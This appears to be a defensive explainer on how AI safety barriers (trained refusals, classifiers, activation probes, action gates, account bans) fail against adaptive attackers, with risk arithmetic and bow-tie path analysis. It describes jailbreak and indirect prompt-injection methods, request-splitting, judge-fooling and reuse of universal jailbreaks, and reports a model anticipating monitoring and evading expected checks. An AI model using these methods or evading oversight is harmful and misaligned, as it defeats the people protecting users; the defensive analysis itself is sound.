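# How to find and fix AI safety barriers that fail when attackers adapt

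## What is a safety barrier, and who is trying to get past it?

A safety barrier is any measure a developer uses to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Much of that knowledge is also useful to doctors, chemists and network defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says that removing all such knowledge from the training data would severely degrade the models for legitimate work. Developers therefore leave much of it in and add barriers: training that makes the model decline certain requests, separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out, rules about who may use which abilities, and checks on what a model may do when it operates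 software on its own.

People attack these barriers with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model or its barriers let through something they should have blocked. An adaptive attacker watches how a barrier responds and changes approach until something gets through, so a barrier that works well against a list of known tricks may work poorly against this kind of attacker.

### A request on its way through a chat service

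A user might ask a chat model for help growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model family, describes most of the barriers this request would meet in a large commercial service.

One barrier is built into the model itself: during training, the developer rewards it for refusing harmful requests. This trained refusal takes into account the whole conversation so far and can stop an answer before any of it is written. When OpenAI tested the refusals of its largest model, Sol, without any other barrier, 94.3% of the responses to the most severe biology prompts were safe, and the model avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless ones. The model normally can't see who is asking or what else the account has been doing. Refusal training also leaves the underlying ability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so a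 reworded request may still bring it out.

The remaining barriers are separate from the model's training. A classifier is a separate model that judges whether an input, an output or a conversation is harmful. An input classifier examines the user's message and can stop it before the main model replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier and trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Because an input classifier cannot see the answer, it may pass a message whose harmless-looking pieces become a harmful request only when the model combines them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in new tests of Anthropic's earlier system.

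An activation probe works on different material. While a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, it multiplies the activations x of each token by learned weights w and averages over the n tokens:

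score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The system converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and intervenes if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Probes need very little extra computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. The Google team estimated that its probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need for the same job. In OpenAI's service, an alarm from the probe pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

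Probes also have weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Probes also have little to detect when the model itself registers a request as harmless. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) traced this weakness to indirect wording. OpenAI fits its probes to Sol and the mid-sized Terra but not to Luna, the smallest model. A barrier's coverage (which steps, attack types and products it acts on, and how well) can therefore differ even within one product family.

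The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. Anthropic's original version saw only the answer, so it could miss text that looks harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. OpenAI divides similar work between a fast model, which checks only whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one, which reasons about flagged cases and blocks high-risk responses. On a set of deliberately hard cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material.

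The barriers described so far act within one conversation. OpenAI also runs automated reviews that look for patterns across conversations, because it expects that anyone serious about a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting and would leave a trail. These reviews can prevent further answers, but the user keeps the ones already given. A person who spreads the work over several accounts also leaves only part of the trail in each.

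Depending on what the reviews find, OpenAI moves the account to stricter blocking, invites the user to apply for a programme for vetted researchers, restricts the sensitive abilities, or suspends or bans the account. The company describes these account actions as a coarse tool, since a legitimate defender's work can look much like an attacker's.

### An action on its way through a gate

An agent is a model that uses tools. It reads files, runs commands and opens web pages, and chooses its next step based on the results, so the harm may come from something it does rather than something it writes. An action gate is a check that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how one works in the company's programming agent.

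Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. The gate lets some actions run immediately, such as file searches, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Deleting shared branches is neither, so the command goes to a classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the first answer is no, it reviews the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. Here it blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal with the reason and may look for a safer approach. After three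 refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the gate stops the agent and refers the matter to a human.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving a command. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where a stranger might have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said had authorised the action.

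The gate replaces an older barrier, the human who clicks "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command each during ordinary work. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was defending a product decision with its own study. But testers were also less likely to stop the command the longer they had worked. The rate fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is hard to explain by the setting alone.

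### The two errors

A barrier can fail by letting harmful requests through or by stopping harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests (or, in some tests, of attempts) that get through. A harmless request that the barrier stops is a false block, which the technical literature calls a false positive. Judging a barrier requires measuring both kinds of error, because a barrier that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also stops every harmless request.

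Most classifiers and probes produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Karne measured this tradeoff with harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and set the thresholds on 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The table covers the harmful requests that the model answered when they were worded indirectly, where a miss by the classifier does damage. Latent Guard reads activations, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a text classifier from OpenAI.

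| Barrier and threshold | Harmless requests blocked, per 10,000 | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, higher threshold | 100 | 76% |
| Latent Guard, lower threshold | 1,000 | about 50% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, higher threshold | 100 | 44% (153 of 344) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, lower threshold | 180 | 34% (116 of 344) |

Lowering Latent Guard's threshold so that it wrongly blocks ten times as many requests reduces its misses by about a third. At the lower threshold, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly block a million of them, which no commercial operator would accept. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal in a month's trial on real traffic.

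The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. They gave false blocks the most weight because they were working on cybersecurity, where an attacker's requests closely resemble a defender's everyday work. An operator more worried about missed attacks can set a safety margin, which means deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. OpenAI moved in that direction with Sol, whose cybersecurity barriers block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models. Users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model.

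Anthropic's gate has no threshold to adjust. Instead, it reduces wrongful blocks by running a slower check after the quick one, which also lets more dangerous actions through. The quick check alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both checks, the gate wrongly blocks only 0.4% but misses 17%, a figure Anthropic derived from just 52 real cases.

Changing a classifier's threshold does not help if the classifier cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and how well it can tell them apart depends on the kind of attack. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a test of Llama Guard, a widely available classifier for harmful text. Llama Guard missed 15% of one collection of rule violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. It missed 46% of instructions planted for agents, with almost the same rate of false blocks.

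### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Each barrier misses some attacks, so developers combine several into a stack, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past every one. The principle, called defence in depth, is much older than AI. Armies used the term for slowing an enemy along successive lines instead of relying on a single front. Nuclear engineers later applied it to reactors, where the metal casing of the fuel, a steel vessel and a containment building must all fail before radioactive material reaches the public. OpenAI also applies the principle to the path to harm, which is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete before serious harm occurs, so that someone who gets help with one step may still fail at the next.

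James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in aviation, medicine and industry, developed the best-known model of layered barriers in the 1990s and popularized it in a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*. In his model, each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese. Some holes come from mistakes by the people doing the work, and others from decisions about design, staffing or maintenance made long before. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they briefly line up through every slice. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the field, uses the same diagram for AI.

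Layering barriers is appealing partly because a few imperfect ones can together stop nearly all attacks. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. More get through when the barriers tend to miss the same attacks, which is called correlated failure.

### Three adversaries

James Reason's Swiss cheese model was developed to explain accidents, in which nobody is looking for holes that line up. AI barriers often face a person or a program that searches for those holes.

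A malicious user talks to the model directly and sees every answer and refusal, but not the classifier's labels, the policy's exact wording or the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI gave its outside testers that hidden information, which let them look for weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. A user can also make many attempts. People Anthropic recruited to attack the production system of Cunningham and colleagues made about 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours. The main limit on a real attacker is account action, because flagged attempts add up and a banned user has to start again under another name.

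Other attackers plant instructions in a web page, an email or a file and wait for someone else's agent to read them, without ever talking to the model themselves. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. These attackers usually can't see the conversation or the refusals, only whether they get the result they wanted, such as a stolen password. They have little room for trial and error in each encounter, and in OpenAI's automated tests the attacker controls only one message. But the same text can reach thousands of agents, and the attacker can practice on a private copy of the product. Taking action against the account involved doesn't help, because it belongs to the victim.

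The AI system can also be the adversary, when it acts outside its permitted scope. Anthropic distinguishes four causes: the agent is overeager and does more than the user wanted, it misjudges the consequences, planted instructions have hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice. An agent can observe more than either human attacker because it works inside the system, reads its files and receives a reason with each refusal. It also gets a new chance at every step. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings OpenAI summarises, gave Sol machine-learning tasks with a strong incentive to cheat. It saw signs that the model anticipated how it might be monitored and, in some cases, took more sophisticated steps than its predecessor to avoid the checks it expected. OpenAI attributes the increase mostly to greater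 persistence. That may well be right, but an agent that tries another route after every refusal is still testing the barrier for gaps, whatever its motive.

### Failure by chance and failure by search

A classifier that misses one harmful request in a thousand fails differently from a valve that sticks once in a thousand openings. The valve's failure rate doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so an engineer can measure it and expect about the same rate next month. The classifier misses a particular kind of input, and that input will probably get through again tomorrow.

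Even an attacker who guesses blindly can get past a barrier by trying many times. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. An adaptive attacker can do better, since each refusal gives some information about where the boundary lies. After the first success, the attacker repeats what worked, so the one-in-a-thousand chance no longer applies. A reusable jailbreak that works for most harmful requests in a whole domain is called a universal jailbreak, and its finder can give it to people who could never have found it themselves.

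A measured failure rate therefore depends on how the tester chose the attacks. A static test uses the same known attacks on every barrier, while in an adaptive test the tester develops attacks against the specific barrier being tested. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models behind the action gate. The firm had optimised the attacks against a Claude model that was not among those three. The test was therefore static for the three models, and it measured a zero failure rate against attacks developed for another model.

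## Why do barriers that pass their tests fail once attackers adapt?

A static test measures the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks. If ten of 1,000 known attacks get through, the rate is 1%, which is a fair forecast for anyone whose requests resemble a random sample of that set. An adaptive attacker instead searches for inputs that get through and then sends only those. The attacker's success then depends on whether such inputs exist and how long they take to find, which the 1% figure doesn't measure.

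*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much more often attacks can succeed once attackers adapt. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, by planting instructions in the material the agent had to read. The strongest existing attack took over the agent 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using one set of tasks and tested them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular workplace. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when retesting twelve published defences. The reported attack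 success rate had been near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most.

### The arithmetic of trying again

For an attacker who learns nothing from failed tries, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ shows how quickly the chance of at least one success grows. For a barrier that misses one try in a thousand, it gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
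| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if each try has a probability p of getting past the barrier, an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Improving a barrier so that it misses one try in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 raises that number from about 3,000 to about 30,000. The people Anthropic recruited to attack its production system made about 198,000 attempts. Banning accounts helps by limiting the number of tries. If the operator bans an account after 20 blocked tries, each account has only about a 2% chance of success against the original barrier. But an attacker with fifty accounts gets 1,000 tries, which raises the chance to about 63%.

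The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Neither assumption is realistic, and the two errors bias the result in opposite directions.

Some requests are much harder to get through than others, which slows the attacker down. CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try at every task had a 57% chance of success, the chance of failing a task all 25 times would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached practically 100%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, as in the calculation above. The average of that chance over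 all prompts shrinks more slowly because a few very resistant prompts take many more tries to get through.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to forecast the result of a long attack from a short one:

share still unbroken after N tries ≈ share still unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, and it is small when many requests are very resistant. Suppose α is 0.4, a value the researchers used in a simulation, and half the requests are still unbroken after 100 tries. After 1,000 tries, about 20% would still be unbroken. In their experiments, forecasts from 100 tries per request missed the true success rate at 1,000 tries by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that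 one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so a tester who allowed only one try per request would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat.

The other error makes the formula too optimistic for the defender, because real attackers learn from their failed tries.

### Fifteen rounds against the same defender

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much attackers gain by learning from failed attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does an office task, such as reviewing an expense claim or extracting tasks from a meeting transcript, and an attacking model writes part of the material. A fixed check on the defender's output decides whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the attacker sees the defender's reply and the result of the check, then writes something new, for up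 to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each pairing fought five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by each point.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
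| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have given two of the three models a perfect score. The rates were still rising when the battles ended, so they could have gone higher than the last row shows.

The near-zero values in the first row partly result from the design, because the researchers revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. A smaller experiment is better evidence that learning matters. On three scenarios, the researchers allowed two kinds of attacker the same number of tries, 15. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, and the one that couldn't won none. With only 36 battles, the second attacker's true success rate could be as high as 10%, but repetition alone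 doesn't explain the first attacker's wins.

The averages also understate the danger from an attacker who can choose the target. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model and scenario, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 battles, or half, and Gemini in 3. In 26 battles, Gemini accepted a false claim of authority and approved a paper it should have rejected, which Opus never did.

An attack that has worked once often works again against the same model. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them three times against each of three models. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 attempts (67%) against the model on which the inputs had originally worked, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two.

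When an attack can be reused, the miss rate rises for everyone who has it. Suppose the barrier that misses 0.1% of tries in testing now gets 1% of its tries from people with a jailbreak that works two-thirds of the time. The miss rate for those people is about 67%, and the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 67%, or about 0.77%. That is nearly eight times the tested rate, even though the barrier hasn't changed.

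Attacks seem to transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. Inputs that beat GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but inputs that beat Gemini also beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern from a public contest in which people attacked 13 models. Operators of weaker models therefore have reason to worry about attacks that others develop against stronger ones.

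### Six assumptions behind a passed test

An operator who uses a good test result to predict how a barrier will perform has to assume that real use will resemble the test. Barriers commonly depend on six such assumptions.

1. Future attacks resemble past ones. A school that blocks a list of gaming sites keeps its pupils off those sites until someone finds one that isn't on the list. CAISI's agent resisted most of the old attacks and few of the new ones.

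2. The attacker gets no useful feedback. A bicycle lock with three dials takes up to 1,000 tries to open if it gives nothing away, but at most 30 if each dial clicks at the right digit. For an attacker facing an AI barrier, a refusal that comes with a reason can work like the click.

3. Harm shows in a single message. A pupil whose homework assistant won't give the answer to a sum can ask for one line of the working at a time. Tests often share this blind spot: *Helpful to a Fault* notes that benchmarks for the misuse of agents mostly use single prompts. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and longer conversations. Attack success against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7% in conversations, while for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite it fell from 34% to 8%, so one result doesn't predict the other. Memory can help the defender. When Jain and colleagues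 let the defending model see the earlier rounds, attackers won 17 of 54 battles instead of 31, and only 8 when their instructions took the defender's memory into account.

4. A blocked attacker stops. A child who gets a no from one parent asks the other. A blocked user can likewise open another account or switch to another company's model, and a blocked agent can try a different command.

5. The barrier's design stays secret. A key under the flowerpot protects a house only while nobody looks there. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, accept that secrecy and complicated defences have protected users from harmful content. They warn that the same secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding the faults first.

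6. The barrier is switched on and configured as tested. A smoke alarm that passed its factory test is no use once someone has taken out the battery because of burnt toast. In Cisco's study, multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 43% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 88% with it off.

Attackers do the most damage when they have both feedback and repeated tries. In the benchmark, they achieved almost nothing with a single try, or with fifteen tries but no feedback. A wrong setting, by contrast, can make a barrier fail without a clever attacker, and testing the correctly configured product will not reveal it.

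### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Researchers studied adaptive attacks for years before chatbots existed, mostly on programs that label pictures. In the standard version of the problem, an attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and succeeds if the program gives the wrong label. Both the limit and the definition of success are exact. The search is also easy to automate, because a computer can calculate how each small change to a pixel affects the error and keep making changes that increase it. Rando and colleagues say that such searches consistently found the worst case and did so better than people. A program that survived a proper search had therefore passed a meaningful test. Even this small problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

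Most of what made those tests work is missing for language models. The input has no natural limit, since any text of any length might produce a harmful answer. The search is also harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, and automatic methods that try to work around this often produce gibberish. In 2025, people inventing attacks by hand still did better than the automatic methods. Language models can now invent some attacks, but each model seems to find only some of the ones that work. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model had, although the pool also included three times as many attack runs.

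Successful attacks are also harder to recognise. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so testers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Attackers can fool the judge along with the barrier. A developer who builds the same judge into the barrier will get a perfect score, because the barrier blocks every answer the judge would have counted as harmful. Fixed checks avoid some of these problems, but the results still depend on the tester's choices. When Jain and colleagues applied a broader check to the same 945 battles, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also change the system without telling anyone, so an outside tester may not be able to repeat an earlier result.

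An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so there may be no single forbidden output to look for. Rando and colleagues make this point in reply to researchers who think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier must still recognise cats under attack. The reply is convincing for dangerous knowledge but weaker for an agent's actions, where a check can often establish whether the agent sent a particular email or deleted a particular file.

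A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence that a barrier is strong for a language model than for an image classifier. The attack may have failed because the barrier is strong or because the tester didn't search well.

### Are real attackers as good as researchers?

Adaptive tests may exaggerate the danger, because researchers often have more time and money than ordinary attackers, and sometimes have direct access to a model's internals. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. A typical malicious user has only a few hours and risks losing their account, so a barrier that fails in the laboratory may still stop nearly everyone who attacks it in practice.

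Static tests of known tricks are largely adequate for casual misuse, because most people who misuse a model casually will probably try tricks they have read about. The public contest that CAISI describes also took a lot of effort. More than 400 participants found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models, but they made over 250,000 attempts, or around 600 each. A service that bans people for flagged requests would have banned many of them long before that.

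Adaptive attacks no longer require an expert. The attackers in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues were commercial models that anyone can rent. A battle took under seven minutes on average and about 28 model calls, counting both sides. These attackers were not especially strong, since a model may refuse to write an attack that a determined person would try. As rented models improve, amateurs will be able to run stronger attacks.

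The objection also assumes that attackers must be able to invent the attacks they use. Saved attacks often work again, so one skilled person can supply thousands of people who couldn't have found the attacks themselves. The average attacker's skill therefore matters less than whether anyone with enough skill has a reason to look for attacks and share them.

The weight this objection deserves depends on the harm. Rando and colleagues distinguish average-case security, where newer models may well have improved, from worst-case security, where the researchers see barely any progress. An operator trying to reduce abusive messages can reasonably care about the average, since each message does a little harm and stopping most of them prevents most of it. If a single success could help someone make a biological weapon, the operator has to plan for the most capable attacker likely to try. Tests for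 such harms should state how much time, access and money the attackers had, so that others can judge whether that was enough.

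## Which points on the way to harm decide how bad it gets?

The operator of a large AI service can't strengthen all its barriers at once. Strengthening a barrier may prevent almost no harm if attackers can take a route that avoids it. The operator therefore needs a map of the ways the harm can come about to identify the barriers that every attacker has to pass.

### Working backwards from the harm

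According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra protection. Older industries set limits on the harm itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold doesn't connect a safety measure to any particular way of causing harm, so it is hard to say how strong the measure needs to be.

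In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat capability scores as one input among several. They recommend setting out every causal step from the source of the danger to the harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. At least one developer has a similar policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps the causal pathways to them, and covers only risks for which the company can define and simulate a threat scenario.

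To see how to draw such a map, suppose a company lets an AI agent read its customer records and handle its email. The outcome to prevent is someone outside the company getting the records. Being this specific helps because people can agree on whether it has happened, while they would argue about a vaguer outcome like "misuse of the agent".

The next step is to list the paths to that outcome. An outsider can plant instructions in an email that the agent reads. A dishonest employee can ask for the records under a pretext. The agent can also overstep on its own, for instance by attaching the full customer file when someone asked it to send a supplier a summary.

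*Open Problems* describes several methods that safety engineers use to find the less obvious paths. In one, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each point in a process and ask what each word would mean there. For example, "more" might lead them to ask what happens if the agent opens more records than its task requires. In another, the fishbone diagram, they start from the bad event and work back through its possible causes. This method works poorly when causes react to one another, as when an attacker changes course after each new barrier, so the operator has to go over the list again after every major repair.

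The operator then splits each path into steps, marks the steps that the paths share, and writes down which barrier acts at each step and what that barrier depends on.

| Step | Paths that need it | Barrier | What the barrier depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a planted email | Outsider | Classifier for planted instructions | New attacks resemble old ones |
| The agent believes a false pretext | Employee | Trained refusal | The harm shows in a single message |
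| The agent decides to send the full file | Overstepping agent | None | |
| The agent opens the records | All three | Limit on records per task | Someone has switched the limit on and set it correctly |
| The agent emails the records outside | All three | Action gate | There is no other way out |

The overstepping agent meets no barrier until it tries to open the records, and that gap is worth fixing. But the last two rows matter more, because a gate on outgoing email acts on all three paths and on any unforeseen path that ends in an email.

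The operator has to check that the gate covers every path. If the agent can also create a public link to a file, the records can leave without an email and bypass the gate. A new product feature can add such a path overnight, so the map needs a date and a list of the features it covered.

### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers in the chemical and oil industries draw a similar map called a bow tie. The middle marks the moment when people lose control of something dangerous, such as a tank overflowing. A line runs in from the left for each possible cause, and a line runs out to the right for each consequence. Barriers on the left-hand lines prevent the loss of control, and those on the right limit the damage.

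For the office agent, the middle might be the moment when it opens the records for a purpose nobody authorised. The classifier, the refusal and the limit on records belong on the left, and the email gate belongs on the right because by then the agent has the records and the company can only keep them from leaving. Researchers have begun to use the method for AI. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked developers of AI agents to take a risk they had tried to reduce, put it in the middle of a bow tie, and name its causes, consequences and the controls on both sides.

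Such a diagram can easily make protection look better than it is. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) shows one from a drilling contractor with 20 preventive barriers and 32 limiting ones. It warns that a long list gives managers a false sense of security, because an accident seems impossible with so many barriers in the way. It recommends counting only barriers that are effective, independent and auditable, which leaves most lines from a cause with one to five.

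"Effective" means that the barrier can stop the threat completely when it works. To do that, an active barrier has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. For example, an emergency shutdown valve is a barrier only in combination with its pressure sensor and controller. Training and audits don't count as barriers, since they only keep barriers in working order.

A barrier is independent if neither the threat nor the failure of another barrier on the same line can disable it. An alarm and a control system that read the same pressure gauge count as one barrier, because a broken gauge disables both. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* adds that a weak safety culture or poor management can also link barriers that look separate.

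These rules shorten the list of barriers for AI services too. A classifier that flags conversations in a report nobody reads detects a problem but doesn't stop it. OpenAI's activation probe can't block an answer without a second check, so the two count as one barrier. The company also sends concerning cases from both the probe and its topic classifiers to the same reasoning model, so anyone who can mislead that model weakens both protections. The trained refusal is more plausibly independent, because OpenAI trains it separately from the classifiers to make them less likely to fail together.

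A bow tie diagram does not show the operator which line to repair first. Johnson and colleagues advise against giving barriers numerical scores, because scoring systems become complicated and people learn to game them. They prefer a colour for each barrier's condition. Colours work for a chemical plant, where corrosion doesn't seek out weak barriers. An operator facing an attacker has to compare whole paths, and even rough numbers help with that.

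### The attacker picks the path

An attacker has to get past every step on a path, so the chance of completing the path can't be higher than the chance of passing its hardest step. If the email gate stops 98% of the attempts that reach it, a path that needs an outgoing email can succeed on at most 2% of attempts, however weak the earlier barriers are. The other barriers on the path add less protection if they fail on the same attacks as the email gate.

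When several paths lead to harm, the attacker has the advantage because they need only one. Suppose a company offers a model through a chat app, a coding agent and a voice assistant. In adaptive tests, 1% of attacks get through in the chat app, 2% in the coding agent and 40% in the voice assistant, and each success does the same harm. An attacker who picks a product at random succeeds about 14% of the time, which is the average of the three rates. An attacker who has tried all three will use the voice assistant and succeed 40% of the time. If the company halves the chat app's rate to 0.5%, the average falls slightly, but this second attacker's success rate stays at 40%.

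The harm is seldom equal, though. A coding agent can carry out an attack that the other two products can only describe, so suppose a success there does 50 times as much harm. An attacker who wants to do the most damage compares the products of pass rate and harm:

expected harm = the highest value of (pass rate × harm) among all paths

If the harms are 1 for the chat app, 50 for the coding agent and 1 for the voice assistant, the products are 0.01, 1.0 and 0.40. The coding agent is now the decisive path, even though it stops 98% of attacks.

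Each repair can move the decisive path somewhere else. In the table, every repair builds on the one before.

| Repair | Chat app | Coding agent | Voice assistant | Attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Coding agent |
| Halve the coding agent's pass rate, to 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Coding agent |
| Halve it again, to 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Voice assistant |
| Cut the voice assistant's pass rate to 10% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Coding agent |

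The first halving reduces the expected harm from 1.00 to 0.50. The second reduces it only to 0.40, because the attacker moves to the voice assistant. Once the coding agent's pass rate falls below 0.8%, further work on it doesn't reduce the harm until someone repairs the voice assistant. Improving the chat app never reduces the harm in this example.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the pass rates and wants to cause the harm the defender fears, which isn't true of many attackers. Someone who only wants a success to boast about will use the voice assistant because it has the highest pass rate, for an expected harm of 0.40. If the company then shuts down the voice assistant, this person will move to the coding agent, which has the next-highest pass rate, 2%. Closing the weakest path would therefore raise the expected harm to 1.0. Before a repair, it helps to predict where the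 attackers it stops will go next.

### The quarrel over threat, vulnerability and consequence

The usual way to rank risks adds another factor, the probability that anyone attacks at all:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In 2008, several of the methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect against terrorists calculated risk by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula that year in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*.

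One of his objections is that the formula ignores links between its factors. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half of all days, burglars try on 10% of days, and they succeed only when the guard is away. Multiplying the 10% threat by the 50% vulnerability gives a successful burglary on 5% of days. But if the burglars watch the building and come only when the guard is away, every attempt succeeds and the true figure is 10%.

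Cox also objects to estimating an intelligent opponent's actions as if they were random events. He recommends a two-level calculation instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence (the inner level), then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage (the outer level). The path comparison above is the inner level, and trying out different repairs is the outer one.

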